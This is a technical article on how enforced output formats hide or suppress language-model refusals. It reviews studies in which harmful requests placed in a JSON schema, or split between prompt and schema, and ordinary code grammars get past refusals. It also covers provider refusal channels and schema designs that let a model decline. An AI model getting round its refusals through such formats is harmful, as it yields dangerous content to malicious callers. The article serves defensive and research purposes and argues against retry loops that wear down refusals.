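The logs contain a harmless prompt, a record that the filter passed it, and an answer that makes no sense as a reply to that prompt. They often lack the schema text, because a service may store the schema only by name or version. Storing the full schema text with each request fixes that. Rerunning the same filter on the prompt and the schema together tests for this cause.

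Writing a harmful request into a schema nearly always takes a malicious caller, since an ordinary developer has no reason to do it. That caller may not be the company running the software, because a platform may accept schemas from its customers and an agent may load tools written by strangers. A schema that contains alarming words can also be innocent. For example, a company that moderates comments needs "threat" and "self-harm" in its list of labels.

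### The software discards or misreads the refusal

Sometimes the model or the provider refuses, but the refusal doesn't reach the user. This can happen without malice.

In the forum thread about null refusals, a developer had made a free-text request and received "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The apology was in the ordinary content field, the refusal field was null and generation had ended normally. Other users answered that the refusal field matters only for JSON output. In a similar thread, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, one participant eventually got a non-null refusal field on a call with a strict schema. Software that checks only this field would have counted both developers' free-text refusals as answers.

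Monitoring can also miss refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that when a classifier stops a response, the refusal arrives as a successful HTTP response or, in a batch job, as a succeeded result. A dashboard that counts errors won't show these refusals. A refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text with no marker.

A refusal can also be lost in the libraries between the provider and the developer's code. In September 2024, *Add refusal* (qhenkart, 2024) added the missing refusal field to a client library for OpenAI's API. Programs built on earlier versions had no such field to read. On Google's developer forum, a reply in *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null* describes the message from Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface as having two keys, content and role. Code moved from OpenAI to Gemini could therefore keep checking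 for a refusal field that never arrives.

Retries can lose a refusal less visibly. OpenAI's guide notes that both a refusal and a length limit can produce output that doesn't match the schema. A program that treats every mismatch as a glitch will ask again. Suppose the lender's software only requests "yes" or "no" in the prompt, with no mask, and throws away anything else. Each attempt has a 0.08 chance of producing a usable word, so the software gets one within ten attempts with probability $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57%. The retry loop discards refusals and keeps the rare usable answer, so it unintentionally conditions on valid output, as described in the previous section.

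If a classifier stops the response halfway through the JSON, a repair library that closes open brackets may turn the fragment into a record that looks complete.

The raw response contains all the evidence of the refusal, whether in the stop reason, the refusal field or a sentence of apology. The application's own records contain only a blank, a default value or an unexplained second request.

### Which check to run first

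The first step is to read the raw response, which takes little effort and shows for certain whether the last cause is responsible. After that, the quickest way to narrow down the other causes is to change one part of the request at a time and see when the refusal comes back.

| Cause | Change that should bring the refusal back | Needs a malicious caller? |
|---|---|---|
| No valid way to decline | Add a decline value to the schema | No |
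| Format outside safety training | Remove the format from the prompt too; turning off the mask is not enough | No |
| Text fixed by the caller | Delete the fixed text and keep the rest of the format | No, but malicious callers use it |
| Harmful content in the schema | Run the filter on the schema as well as the prompt | Nearly always |
| Refusal discarded or misread | None, because the raw response already contains it | No |

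Each version needs several runs. If a format has cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to 50%, a single run still shows a refusal half the time, and the format looks harmless. Ten runs are enough to catch a drop of that size, because the chance of ten refusals in a row at a true rate of 50% is 1 in 1,024, but they are not enough to catch a drop from 100% to 95%.

Causes can also occur together. If a form has no decline value and safety training didn't cover it, fixing only one of these problems will seem to have little effect. Both causes may affect Llama-3.1-8B, which answered almost as often after Chen and colleagues restored its option to refuse.

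## What published tests have measured

Most of the published figures on enforced formats come from two groups whose lead authors are both named Zhang. Zhang and colleagues, who recorded the token probabilities of Phi-3.5-MoE, tested attacks in which callers deliberately use a schema to get past refusals. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether an ordinary programming-language grammar reduces refusals without any special construction. Both groups report attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer, and both used another language model to judge the answers.

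### Harmful requests in the schema

Zhang and colleagues used 13 models and five public benchmarks, which together contain 1,471 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave specific content that met the harmful request, so failing to refuse was not enough. GPT-4o scored the answers.

Their first family of attacks puts the harmful request in the schema and leaves the prompt looking harmless. With no schema audit (a check of the caller's schema before generation), it succeeded 95.8% of the time, averaged over the five benchmarks and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same requests sent directly succeeded about 21% of the time on the same three models. GPT-4o's results show how much the direct rate depends on the benchmark:

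| Benchmark | Requests | Success when asked directly | Success with the request in the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.2% | 100.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 311 | 5.1% | 99.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench | 100 | 26.0% | 100.0% |
| SorryBench | 440 | 33.9% | 96.4% |

GPT-4o already answered a third of the SorryBench requests when asked directly, so the 96.4% success rate in the last row is a gain of about 62 percentage points, compared with nearly 99 for AdvBench. The success rate alone doesn't show this difference in gains. SorryBench covers 44 categories, and some of its requests are probably mild enough that reasonable people would disagree about refusing them.

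About 94% of GPT-4o's direct answers to AdvBench were short, nearly identical refusals, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to an outside filter that replaces the model's own text. Another 25 of the 520 answers were longer refusals, which they attribute to the model's training, and 6 were harmful. If they are right about the filter, the first row mostly compares requests that the filter caught with requests it didn't recognise, and the jump from 1.2% to 100% doesn't show how often GPT-4o itself would have refused.

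The researchers ran the smaller open models on their own servers, so no provider's filter affected those results. The first family succeeded on 95.8% to 100% of AdvBench requests across nine models, five of them smaller open ones. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were about the same with two grammar engines and two kinds of server, so a bug in one piece of software doesn't explain them. The Outlines engine gave slightly lower rates because it sometimes produced empty output or strings of whitespace, which counted as failures.

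The second family of attacks divides the harmful request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful alone. Without a schema audit, its average success rate across the five benchmarks was 94.3% on GPT-5, 94.7% on gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), 97.5% on DeepSeek-R1 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An audit stopped most attacks from the first family but few from the second.

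The study has no direct-request baselines for these four models, which are the strongest it covers. The nearest substitute is the other group's work on requests for malicious code, where GPT-5 gave harmful answers to about 32% of direct requests and gpt-oss-120b to about 13%. The requests and the judge were different, so subtracting these rates from the study's would be meaningless, but both are far below 94%.

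### An ordinary code grammar

Zhang, Lu and Li sent 502 undisguised requests for malicious code, 182 from the benchmark RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench, and then sent the same requests with a standard Python grammar enforced on the output. Such a grammar allows English sentences only in comments and strings. A developer might well use the same grammar to ensure that code always parses.

The researchers tested ten models, five on their own hardware (four Qwen2.5 models and LLaMA3-8B) and five through commercial APIs. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave each answer two scores, one for whether it was harmful and a stricter one for whether the code did what the request asked. The rates below give the two benchmarks equal weight.

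| Model | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, Python grammar | Functional, no grammar | Functional, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 52.8% | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9% | 65.5% | 7.5% | 26.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 83.4% | 10.1% | 49.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.5% | 66.7% | 35.2% | 32.9% |
| Average of five API models | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |
| Average of five local models | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |

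For the API models, the grammar roughly tripled both rates. The local models' rate of harmful answers had less room to rise, because they already gave such answers to more than half of the direct requests. The grammar raised it by 27 points to 81.8%, compared with a 45-point rise to 67.4% for the API models.

Python isn't special. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, grammars for C++ and Java also pushed the harmful rate from well below 40% to above 70%.

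GPT-5 was more resistant than the other API models. The researchers read individual cases and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often wrote placeholder code that does nothing, which amounts to refusing within the format. This behavior depended on the grammar, and under a different one GPT-5's harmful rate on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

GPT-5's rate in this study is far below the 94.3% it had against schema-based attacks. One likely reason is that the code requests were not hidden, so the model and any filter could recognise them. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

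Enforcing a grammar doesn't always produce harmful answers. Zhang, Lu and Li also ran an earlier attack, from 2025, that builds a grammar for each request. It raised the API models' average only from 22.0% to 27.7%, and on the local models it averaged about 30%, well below the result of asking directly. The researchers suspect that many attacks make the answers worse, which matters a lot when the answer has to be working code.

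### How much depends on the judge

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing attacks, none based on an enforced format, on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and scored the answers to 50 AdvBench requests in three ways. One family of attacks, which relies on translating the request into less widely used languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a keyword check for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

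A keyword check would be even worse for structured output. The mask blocks the usual apologies, so the check would count any completed form as compliance, whatever it contained. The loan form that accepts only "yes" or "no" would score 100% compliance on any set of requests, even when its answers made no sense. To their credit, neither of the two Zhang groups relied on keywords for its main results.

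Language-model judges make mistakes too. In an early comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a judge that didn't understand Zulu or Base64 (a way of encoding text as letters and digits). They warn that the success rates of 66.8% and 67.9% for those two cases are artefacts of the judge, and they used GPT-4o as the judge in later tests. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so it scored its own answers. It's hard to say which way that would bias the results.

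Zhang, Lu and Li checked their judge against people on 100 randomly chosen answers. The two agreed on 87% of the harmfulness scores and 85% of the functional ones. If errors were equally common in every condition, a 13% error rate is too small to account for the main finding. Even if every disagreement was a harmless answer that the judge had scored as harmful, the API models' rate under the grammar would fall from 67.4% to about 54%, which is still more than twice the uncorrected rate for direct requests. But 100 answers are too few to examine each condition separately, so the check would not show whether the judge was mostly accurate on refusals but too often scored code as harmful.

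Neither kind of judge is always stricter, so no one can correct for the judge by assuming that one is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found one attack family that a trained classifier scored at 0% and a language-model judge at 37.3%, while for the translation family the classifier gave the higher score. They recommend having several judges score the same saved answers. Verified academic researchers can request the run logs behind the schema-based attacks, so they could do this without rerunning the attacks.

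Results also depend on the number of attempts. The schema-based attacks need only about one query per request, and the code study averaged its three runs instead of keeping the worst answer from each. Repeating requests could produce more harmful answers, with or without a format. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, unchanged and in free text, and the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Direct-request rates based on a single try therefore understate how often a model eventually gives a harmful answer, and repetition alone may produce part of the apparent effect of a format.

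### Harmful-looking and useful answers

An answer can be harmful in tone but useless, so the code study tries to count functional code separately. On MalwareBench, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 31.9% of direct requests, but gave code that did what was asked for only 4.1%. With the grammar, these figures rose to 50.1% and 19.1%. The functional rate gives a better idea of the practical danger, but it is an estimate because the judge read the code and didn't run it.

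Zhang and colleagues addressed the same problem with a combined score:

$$\text{score} = \text{success rate} \times \frac{\text{convincing} + \text{specific}}{2}$$

A language model rates how convincing and how specific the answers are, each from 0 to 1. In tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on AdvBench, the second family of schema-based attacks scored 0.98, while three prompt-based attacks scored 0.10, 0.23 and 0.87. A high score rules out vague or evasive answers but not incorrect ones, because a wrong answer can also be convincing and specific.

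Chen and colleagues also applied a stricter measure in their multiple-choice tests, counting only answers with concrete steps or information that would substantially help someone cause harm. Averaged over 15 model settings, the share of answers that met it in Chinese rose from 4.7% for open questions to 53.4% for multiple choice with a reason. In English it rose from 5.0% to 51.7%. The models were therefore often giving harmful detail as well as picking a letter. For the broader success rate, the researchers used three GPT-4o prompts to label each answer and settled disagreements by hand. The three prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), although prompts to the same model could make the same mistakes.

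The highest success rates in that study, 82.7% for GPT-5 and 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, were on multiple-choice questions that GPT-5 had written, and they deserve less weight. On questions that people had written, GPT-5's highest rate across all the prompt formats was 1.7% in Chinese and 4.3% in English, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 5.7% and 4.7%. Chen and colleagues didn't apply the stricter measure to the model-written questions, and they note that such questions may be more ambiguous. Some of the increase may therefore come from models answering questions that were less clearly harmful.

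Weak models can fail at an attack without refusing it. In tests on 50 requests, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 84% of the time with the first family of schema-based attacks but only 24% with the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to ability, because the second family requires more reasoning. They give the same explanation for GPT-4o-mini's average of 86.4%, which was lower than the flagship models' averages. LLaMA3-8B's results in the code table seem to be another case, since the grammar raised its harmful rate by 12 points while its functional rate fell slightly. A company that takes a small model's low attack success rate as evidence of sound refusals may therefore get more harmful answers when it upgrades to a more capable model.

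Stronger models lose less of their ability when an attack succeeds. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic ran 28 attacks on Claude models and measured performance on five benchmarks (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. A mask that enforces an output format may cause a further loss, as Reddy and colleagues found on maths problems, but nobody seems to have measured that loss on harmful requests.

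### Disclosure, replication and newer models

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Google in early 2025, and the embargo has passed. They also told the maintainers of XGrammar, who acknowledged the vulnerability. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the disclosure, so whatever the company had done by the time of the test didn't stop the second family on that model. Either company could have fixed the problem since the tests without outsiders knowing, and the published numbers wouldn't reflect that.

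The study is due to appear at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026. Its materials carry the ACM's "Results Reproduced" badge, which means that people outside the research team obtained the main results using, at least in part, the team's own materials. This is a useful check against errors in the reported numbers, but it doesn't test whether a different team with its own code, requests and judge would find the same thing. Zhang and colleagues do cite someone else's informal public report of the first weakness.

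As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a full replication of either study, and no published test of enforced formats appears to cover a model released since mid-2026. GPT-5 is the newest closed flagship model in both studies. The schema-based study left out Anthropic's models because the company's API didn't offer schema enforcement at the time. The API now offers it, but measurements for those models are still missing.

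## How commercial APIs report refusals and how software should handle them

Even when a model refuses despite the required format, the calling software may not recognise the refusal. Providers therefore offer a refusal channel, which is a part of the API response that reports refusals separately from the formatted answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each designed theirs differently, and each can decline a request in more than one way. As of early October 2026, no single check catches every refusal from any one provider.

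### OpenAI

Where OpenAI reports a refusal depends on the interface. In Chat Completions, the message has a `refusal` field, which holds either the text of the refusal or `null`. In the newer Responses interface, a message contains a list of items, and a refusal appears as an item of type `refusal` in place of the answer. Code that looks for a `refusal` field on the message itself won't find one.

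Content-filter stops are reported separately from refusals. Chat Completions gives the finish reason `content_filter`, while the Responses API marks the whole response `incomplete` and gives `content_filter` as the reason. The Responses API also uses `incomplete` for an answer that hit the length limit, so software has to read the reason to tell the two apart.

OpenAI's 2024 announcement promised output matching the schema only if the response contained no refusal and was not interrupted. The announcement describes `refusal` first as a string and later as a boolean that becomes true. In its sample response, the field contains a string, so a program that tests whether `refusal` is exactly `true` would never detect a refusal.

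Some requests end in an error instead of a response. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, classifiers rate requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation whose requests are repeatedly rated high-risk gets an error. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, `cyber_policy`, for models with strong hacking capabilities. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, a single suspicious request can trigger this error, even partway through a streamed response (one that arrives piece by piece). In August 2025, a developer reported in the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* that the API had rejected a prompt with an `invalid_request_error` and a message that the prompt might violate the usage policy. A program that checks only the refusal field could handle this error as a bug in its own request.

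### Anthropic

Anthropic lists three kinds of refusal. When a classifier stops a response, the API reports the stop reason `refusal`. When a request fails input or copyright validation, the API returns an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. When the model itself declines, it writes ordinary text.

A classifier stop provides the most information. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a `stop_details` object containing a policy area, such as `cyber` or `bio`, and a human-readable explanation. Both can be null, and the explanation's wording can change, so software should check the stop reason and never the explanation. The response is empty if the classifier acts before the model writes anything, but it may contain partial text if the classifier acts later, and Anthropic tells developers to discard that text.

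The 400 error is a weaker sign of a refusal because the API also returns it when a schema uses an unsupported feature or is too complex to compile. Counting every 400 error as a refusal would inflate the refusal rate.

Anthropic says that if Claude refuses a structured output request for safety reasons, the response has the stop reason `refusal` and may not match the schema, because the refusal message takes precedence. This is hard to reconcile with the three-way list, where the model's own refusals are ordinary text and the stop reason comes from classifiers. It is therefore unclear what the API returns when the model declines a request with a schema and no classifier fires. Software should handle a `refusal` stop reason, a sentence that isn't JSON, and valid JSON containing an apology.

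Anthropic's grammar doesn't apply to thinking, tool calls or tool results, and it restarts for each section. Developers can enforce a tool's schema separately. A model that decides to decline while thinking still needs a way to say so once the formatted answer begins. Anthropic also doesn't allow prefill with JSON outputs, so a caller can't write the opening of a formatted answer.

A schema can cause a refusal. Anthropic's classifiers may stop a request that asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and a JSON field called `reasoning` or `thinking` can trigger this. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, by contrast, recommends a separate field for reasoning and shows a schema with one called `reasoning_steps`. A developer who moves that schema to Anthropic could start getting refusals for harmless questions. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation instead.

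### Google

Google reports the same kind of block differently in its two interfaces. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a filter block in the Interactions API produces a 400 error with a code such as `safety`, `jailbreak` or `prohibited_content`, and the API doesn't return the blocked content. A background request gets the status `failed`, and a streamed one ends with an error event.

In the older interface, which Google's *Safety and content filters* describes, the block appears inside the response. If the prompt is blocked, the response includes a block reason. A blocked answer has no content and a finish reason such as `SAFETY`, and Google's Python example prints its text as `None`. Software that only catches exceptions would miss these blocks, and software that only checks responses would crash when the Interactions API raises an exception.

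The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later, although protections against the worst content, such as material that endangers children, always stay on. Most other refusals therefore have to come from the model itself, and no documented finish reason is specific to them. Google says that its image models usually explain in text that they can't make the image, and that the finish reason is `STOP`, as for any normal answer.

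Text models probably behave similarly, but that is an inference. If they do, a refusal would have to fit the developer's schema, because Google's guide to structured outputs describes responses that adhere to it.

### Self-hosted servers

A company that runs an open model on vLLM has no provider to add a refusal channel. If the mask covers the whole answer, the model can refuse only within the required format. Copying OpenAI's response format, including the `refusal` key, would not help, because a mask cannot move a refusal into that key.

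The company's own software has to define what a refusal looks like and report refusals, whether the company applies the schema to only part of the output or runs its own classifier.

| Service | Who declines | Where it appears | Does the schema still hold? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model | `refusal` field or item | No | Documented |
| OpenAI | Content filter | Finish reason or incomplete status | Not reliably; JSON may be partial | Documented |
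| OpenAI | Safety checks on requests | API error | No complete answer | Documented |
| Anthropic | Classifier | Stop reason `refusal` | No; answer may be empty or partial | Documented |
| Anthropic | Input validation | 400 error | No answer | Documented |
| Anthropic | Model | Ordinary text | Unclear when a schema is in force | Partly documented |
| Google, Interactions API | Filter | 400 error with a code | No answer | Documented |
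| Google, older interface | Filter | Block reason or finish reason | No answer | Documented |
| Google | Model | Ordinary text | Probably, so the refusal must fit the form | Inferred from image models |
| vLLM with a full mask | Model | Inside the form, if there is room | Yes, if the answer is complete | Inferred from masking |

### Can the model reach the refusal channel?

A refusal field helps only if the model can still refuse while its output is constrained to a schema. OpenAI's 2024 announcement says it can, but doesn't explain how a refusal such as "I'm sorry" gets past the mask that blocks tokens that don't fit the schema.

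The model may choose between answering and refusing before the grammar starts. If so, it may be unable to refuse when it recognises a problem only after filling in the first field. Alternatively, a separate system may make the decision, in which case the refusal field would work only for requests the system recognises. The documentation is compatible with both possibilities.

Developer reports are mixed. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a participant tested strict schemas on gpt-4o-mini in late 2024. When the schema had one integer field, the model returned `{"word_count": 0}` with a null refusal. When the schema had a text field, the apology appeared there. The participant eventually got a non-null refusal from gpt-4o-2024-11-20, with no content and the ordinary finish reason `stop`.

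So the model used the field at least once under a strict schema. One person's few calls to 2024 models can't show how often that happens, or whether current models do it. The zero is the more worrying result, because a database would store it as a real word count.

Anthropic's classifiers don't depend on such a route, because they run outside the mask, but they stop only what they recognise.

### A handling procedure

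The safest approach is to sort every call into one of a few outcomes before any other code touches the answer. In this sketch, `call` is a record that the application fills in from whichever provider it uses, including the refusal text from either OpenAI interface:

```python
POLICY_ERRORS = {"cyber_policy", "safety", "jailbreak",
                 "prohibited_content", "blocklist"}
DECLINED = {"refusal", "content_filter", "SAFETY",
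            "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", "SPII"}
CUT_OFF = {"length", "max_output_tokens", "max_tokens",
           "MAX_TOKENS", "model_context_window_exceeded"}

def outcome(call):
    if call.error:
        return "declined" if call.error.code in POLICY_ERRORS else "failed"
    if call.refusal or call.block_reason or call.stop_reason in DECLINED:
        return "declined"
    if call.stop_reason in CUT_OFF:
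        return "cut_off"
    if not matches_schema(call.text):
        return "review"
    return "answered"
```

Software should check for a refusal before parsing because a refused response may have no content, which would crash a parser, or an incomplete object, which a repair library could complete as if it were a normal answer.

A declined request is a normal result, even when the provider delivers it as an error. The gardening app should store the status "declined", leave `likely_cause` blank and tell the user that it can't answer this question. If the app raises a generic exception instead, the error handler will probably send the request again.

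Anthropic recommends retrying a cut-off answer with a higher length limit. One retry is reasonable, but if the second answer is also cut off, someone should investigate, because a blocked end token may be the cause. Raising the limit won't help if the answer has filled the model's whole context window (the most text it can handle at once), which Anthropic's API reports with a separate stop reason, `model_context_window_exceeded`.

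"Review" covers answers that ended normally but don't match the schema. Many will be refusals in plain prose, especially where the developer asked for JSON only in the prompt. Some will be harmless mismatches, such as capitalisation differences in Anthropic's enumerated values, which a case-insensitive comparison avoids.

"Answered" means only that the software found no sign of a refusal. An apology in the `advice` field would still be classed as answered, so the schema needs a value the model can use to decline.

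Streaming needs extra care because the refusal signal often comes last. OpenAI's client libraries let an application show each JSON field as it arrives, and Anthropic's API sends the stop reason only near the end of the stream. The gardening app could show "overwatering" on a card seconds before a classifier stops the response. Showing a provisional card may be acceptable, but the software should wait for the final stop reason before saving the record, sending an email or running a tool.

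Anthropic's batch service marks refused requests as `succeeded`, so a nightly job of 10,000 gardening questions could report 10,000 successes even if 40 were refusals. The software has to check each result with the same function it uses for live responses.

In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, which normally means the model finished. Anthropic tells developers to treat the turn as refused if either the stop reason or the stop details indicate a refusal.

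Logs should record refusals separately from errors, with the provider, model, policy category, full schema, and the field or code that reported the refusal. With the field or code recorded, developers can notice if, for example, the refusal field stays empty for a month while apologies keep appearing in text fields. A sudden rise in refusals after a schema change is worth checking, because a new field name may have caused it.

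### Why a retry loop must stop at a refusal

The lender's retry loop, described earlier, started from an 8% chance of a usable answer per attempt. Even a much smaller chance adds up. If a model complies with a particular request only 2% of the time, the chance of at least one answer within $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

With one attempt, that is 2%. With three it is about 6%, with ten about 18%, and with fifty about 64%.

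The loop also multiplies traffic. For 1,000 such requests, a program without retries makes 1,000 calls and gets about 20 answers, while one that tries each request up to ten times makes about 9,150 calls and gets about 183 answers. A provider that flags these calls would flag roughly nine times as many from the same users. OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly reach high risk ratings and can cut off their access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. A company could therefore lose its access because its software retried a small number of real requests.

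The 18% figure is an upper limit if 2% is the average over many different requests and the attempts on each one are independent. Retries would add nothing if some requests always got an answer and the others never did. The test in which Llama 2 gave a harmful answer to half of its requests within 100 attempts suggests that retries can also add a lot in practice. A developer rarely knows which case applies, so the safe rule is not to retry a refused request on the same model. Software can still retry as usual after network failures and rate limits.

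This rule has a drawback when a refusal is a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security or biology work can trigger its classifiers, and it recommends sending a refused request to a different Claude model. A beta feature lets the API do this automatically, using either a model that Anthropic picks for the policy category or a list of up to three models from the developer. Only a classifier stop triggers this feature. Anthropic explains that it sets safeguards for each model according to what that model can do, so a less capable model may be able to answer safely.

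A planned fallback of this kind is easier to justify than a retry loop, since the provider chooses or approves the models and the number of attempts is small. It still gives the request another chance to be answered, so the software should log both the refusal and the model that finally answered. If the fallback model also refuses, the software should treat that refusal as final.

Fallback also complicates streamed JSON. If a classifier stops the first model partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already sent, so a single record could contain a cause written by one model and advice written by another. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again, which seems safer for structured output.

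Automatically rewording a refused request is no better than repeating it. OpenAI says rewording doesn't change whether it allows a request, although a person with a legitimate need can narrow the question and explain its purpose. In a conversation, the software should also remove the refused turn before continuing. Anthropic warns that otherwise the refusals will continue, so a single refused message in the gardening app could block every later question about tomatoes.

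## Adding a way to decline to a schema or a decoder

The loan form from earlier, which turned a 90% chance of declining into a "no", looks like this as a JSON schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "trustworthy": {"type": "string", "enum": ["yes", "no"]}
  },
  "required": ["trustworthy"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The lender can fix it in several ways without changing the model. A company that runs its own model can also change the decoder, the software that picks each token.

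### A third value in the list

The smallest repair is to add a decline value to the list:

```json
"trustworthy": {"type": "string", "enum": ["yes", "no", "cannot_judge"]}
```

The mask now allows the model to decline, but the model still has to give the new value some probability. It had put 0.90 on the opening of a refusal in prose, which the mask still blocks. If a third of that, 0.30, moves to "cannot_judge", the allowed tokens add up to 0.38 and "cannot_judge" gets 0.30 / 0.38, or 79%. If only 0.02 moves, the allowed tokens add up to 0.10, so "cannot_judge" gets 20% and "no" gets 60%.

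How much adding a way to decline changes a model's behavior probably depends on whether the model has read about the option. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models see the schema in some form, but an engine that only masks disallowed tokens never shows the model the list of options, so the developer has to put them in the prompt. OpenAI recommends prompt instructions for handling unsuitable input even though its models see the schema, because they try to follow it even when the input is unrelated, and may invent values.

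The wording of the instruction matters too. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions with no correct option, distinguishes between telling the model to abstain if it is unsure and telling it to abstain if none of the choices is correct. For the lender, the second kind of instruction might be "choose cannot_judge if the application contains no financial information". This is narrower, so the model should be less likely to choose cannot_judge when an application is merely difficult. Developers can try different wordings without waiting for the grammar to recompile, since Anthropic doesn't recompile it when only a description changes.

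A decline value also covers cases that the refusal fields of commercial APIs weren't built for. In the OpenAI forum thread *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a developer extracting information from images wanted the model to refuse when an image showed nothing. Because a blank photo isn't unsafe, the schema needs its own value for this case rather than a safety refusal.

### Null

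Allowing `null` does much the same job:

```json
"trustworthy": {"type": ["string", "null"], "enum": ["yes", "no", null]}
```

OpenAI's guide makes a temperature unit optional by allowing the type `null`, but the unit's list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". Under the ordinary rules of JSON Schema, a value has to satisfy both the type and the list, so `null` would fail. OpenAI's engine may be more lenient, but including `null` in the list is safer.

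The bigger drawback of `null` is that databases already use it for "not filled in yet", and plenty of code replaces it with a default. A lender whose default is "no" would then record a "no" when the model had declined to judge. "cannot_judge" is harder to confuse with a missing value.

### A union of an answer and a decline

A union lets the output take one of several shapes. Here the model returns either an answer object or a decline object:

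```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"type": "string", "const": "declined"},
            "reason": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["not_enough_information", "should_not_answer", "other"]
            }
          },
          "required": ["status", "reason"],
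          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"type": "string", "const": "answered"},
            "evidence": {"type": "string"},
            "trustworthy": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["yes", "no", "cannot_judge"]
            }
          },
          "required": ["status", "evidence", "trustworthy"],
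          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The outer `result` field is there because OpenAI requires the top level of a schema to be an object and allows unions only below that level.

If the lender had added a `status` field to the original form instead of using a union, a model that declined would still have to fill in `trustworthy`, because OpenAI makes every field required. It could return "declined" and "no" together, and software that reads only `trustworthy` would reject the applicant. The union avoids this because its decline object has no `trustworthy` field.

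The answer object keeps "cannot_judge" because the mask prevents the model from switching to the decline object once it has written "answered" for `status`. Without that option, a model that found no evidence while writing the `evidence` field would have to choose "yes" or "no".

Putting the whole answer in a union, rather than making every field nullable, also helps a schema stay within a limit on Anthropic's API, which accepts at most 16 parameters with union types per request, counted across all strict schemas. A form with 20 nullable fields would exceed that limit, while the single `anyOf` above should count once.

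### Where the decline field goes

The `status` field has to be required. Anthropic's API writes optional fields last, so if `status` were optional, the model would give its judgement before it had a chance to decline.

The main reason to let a model decline before it fills in other fields is that safety training largely affects the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found in free text, and the model tends to stay consistent with each field it completes. Declining first also helps streaming software, which learns about the decline before it has shown the user anything.

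The argument for putting reasoning first is that a model often can't tell whether it has enough information until it has worked through the case. An application with a salary, two old debts and a gap in employment may or may not support a judgement. If `status` comes first, the model has to choose a one-word answer before working through these details. Tam and colleagues (2024), cited in Verma's *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), found that format restrictions worsen reasoning even when parse errors are rare.

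Reasoning first doesn't guarantee a sensible decision, though. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models reason before choosing between "true", "false" and "unknown" on logic questions whose answer was always true or false. In 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "unknown", a second model judged that the written reasoning had already reached the correct answer. Moving "unknown" from last to first or second in the list changed how often models chose it by at most 4.1 percentage points. This tested the order of options, not the order of fields, so the evidence on field order is indirect.

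The best field order probably depends on why the model might decline. If the request itself is the problem, `status` should come first, because the model can usually detect the problem from the request, and working through the request in a text field may put unwanted content in the record. If the information may be insufficient, the model needs to examine it first, and the later "cannot_judge" option lets it decline afterwards. The schema above allows both.

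A model that can think before it answers avoids most of this problem, because it can decide whether to decline before it writes the first field. But Anthropic bills thinking as output, even when the API doesn't return the text, and counts it towards the length limit, so a form that used to fit may get cut off.

Naming the field `evidence` instead of `reasoning` should avoid the refusals over reasoning fields described earlier. Anthropic warns that the wording that triggers these refusals may also be in a system prompt or tool description. It recommends no fallback model for this kind of refusal, so the developer has to change the wording.

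### Models that decline too often

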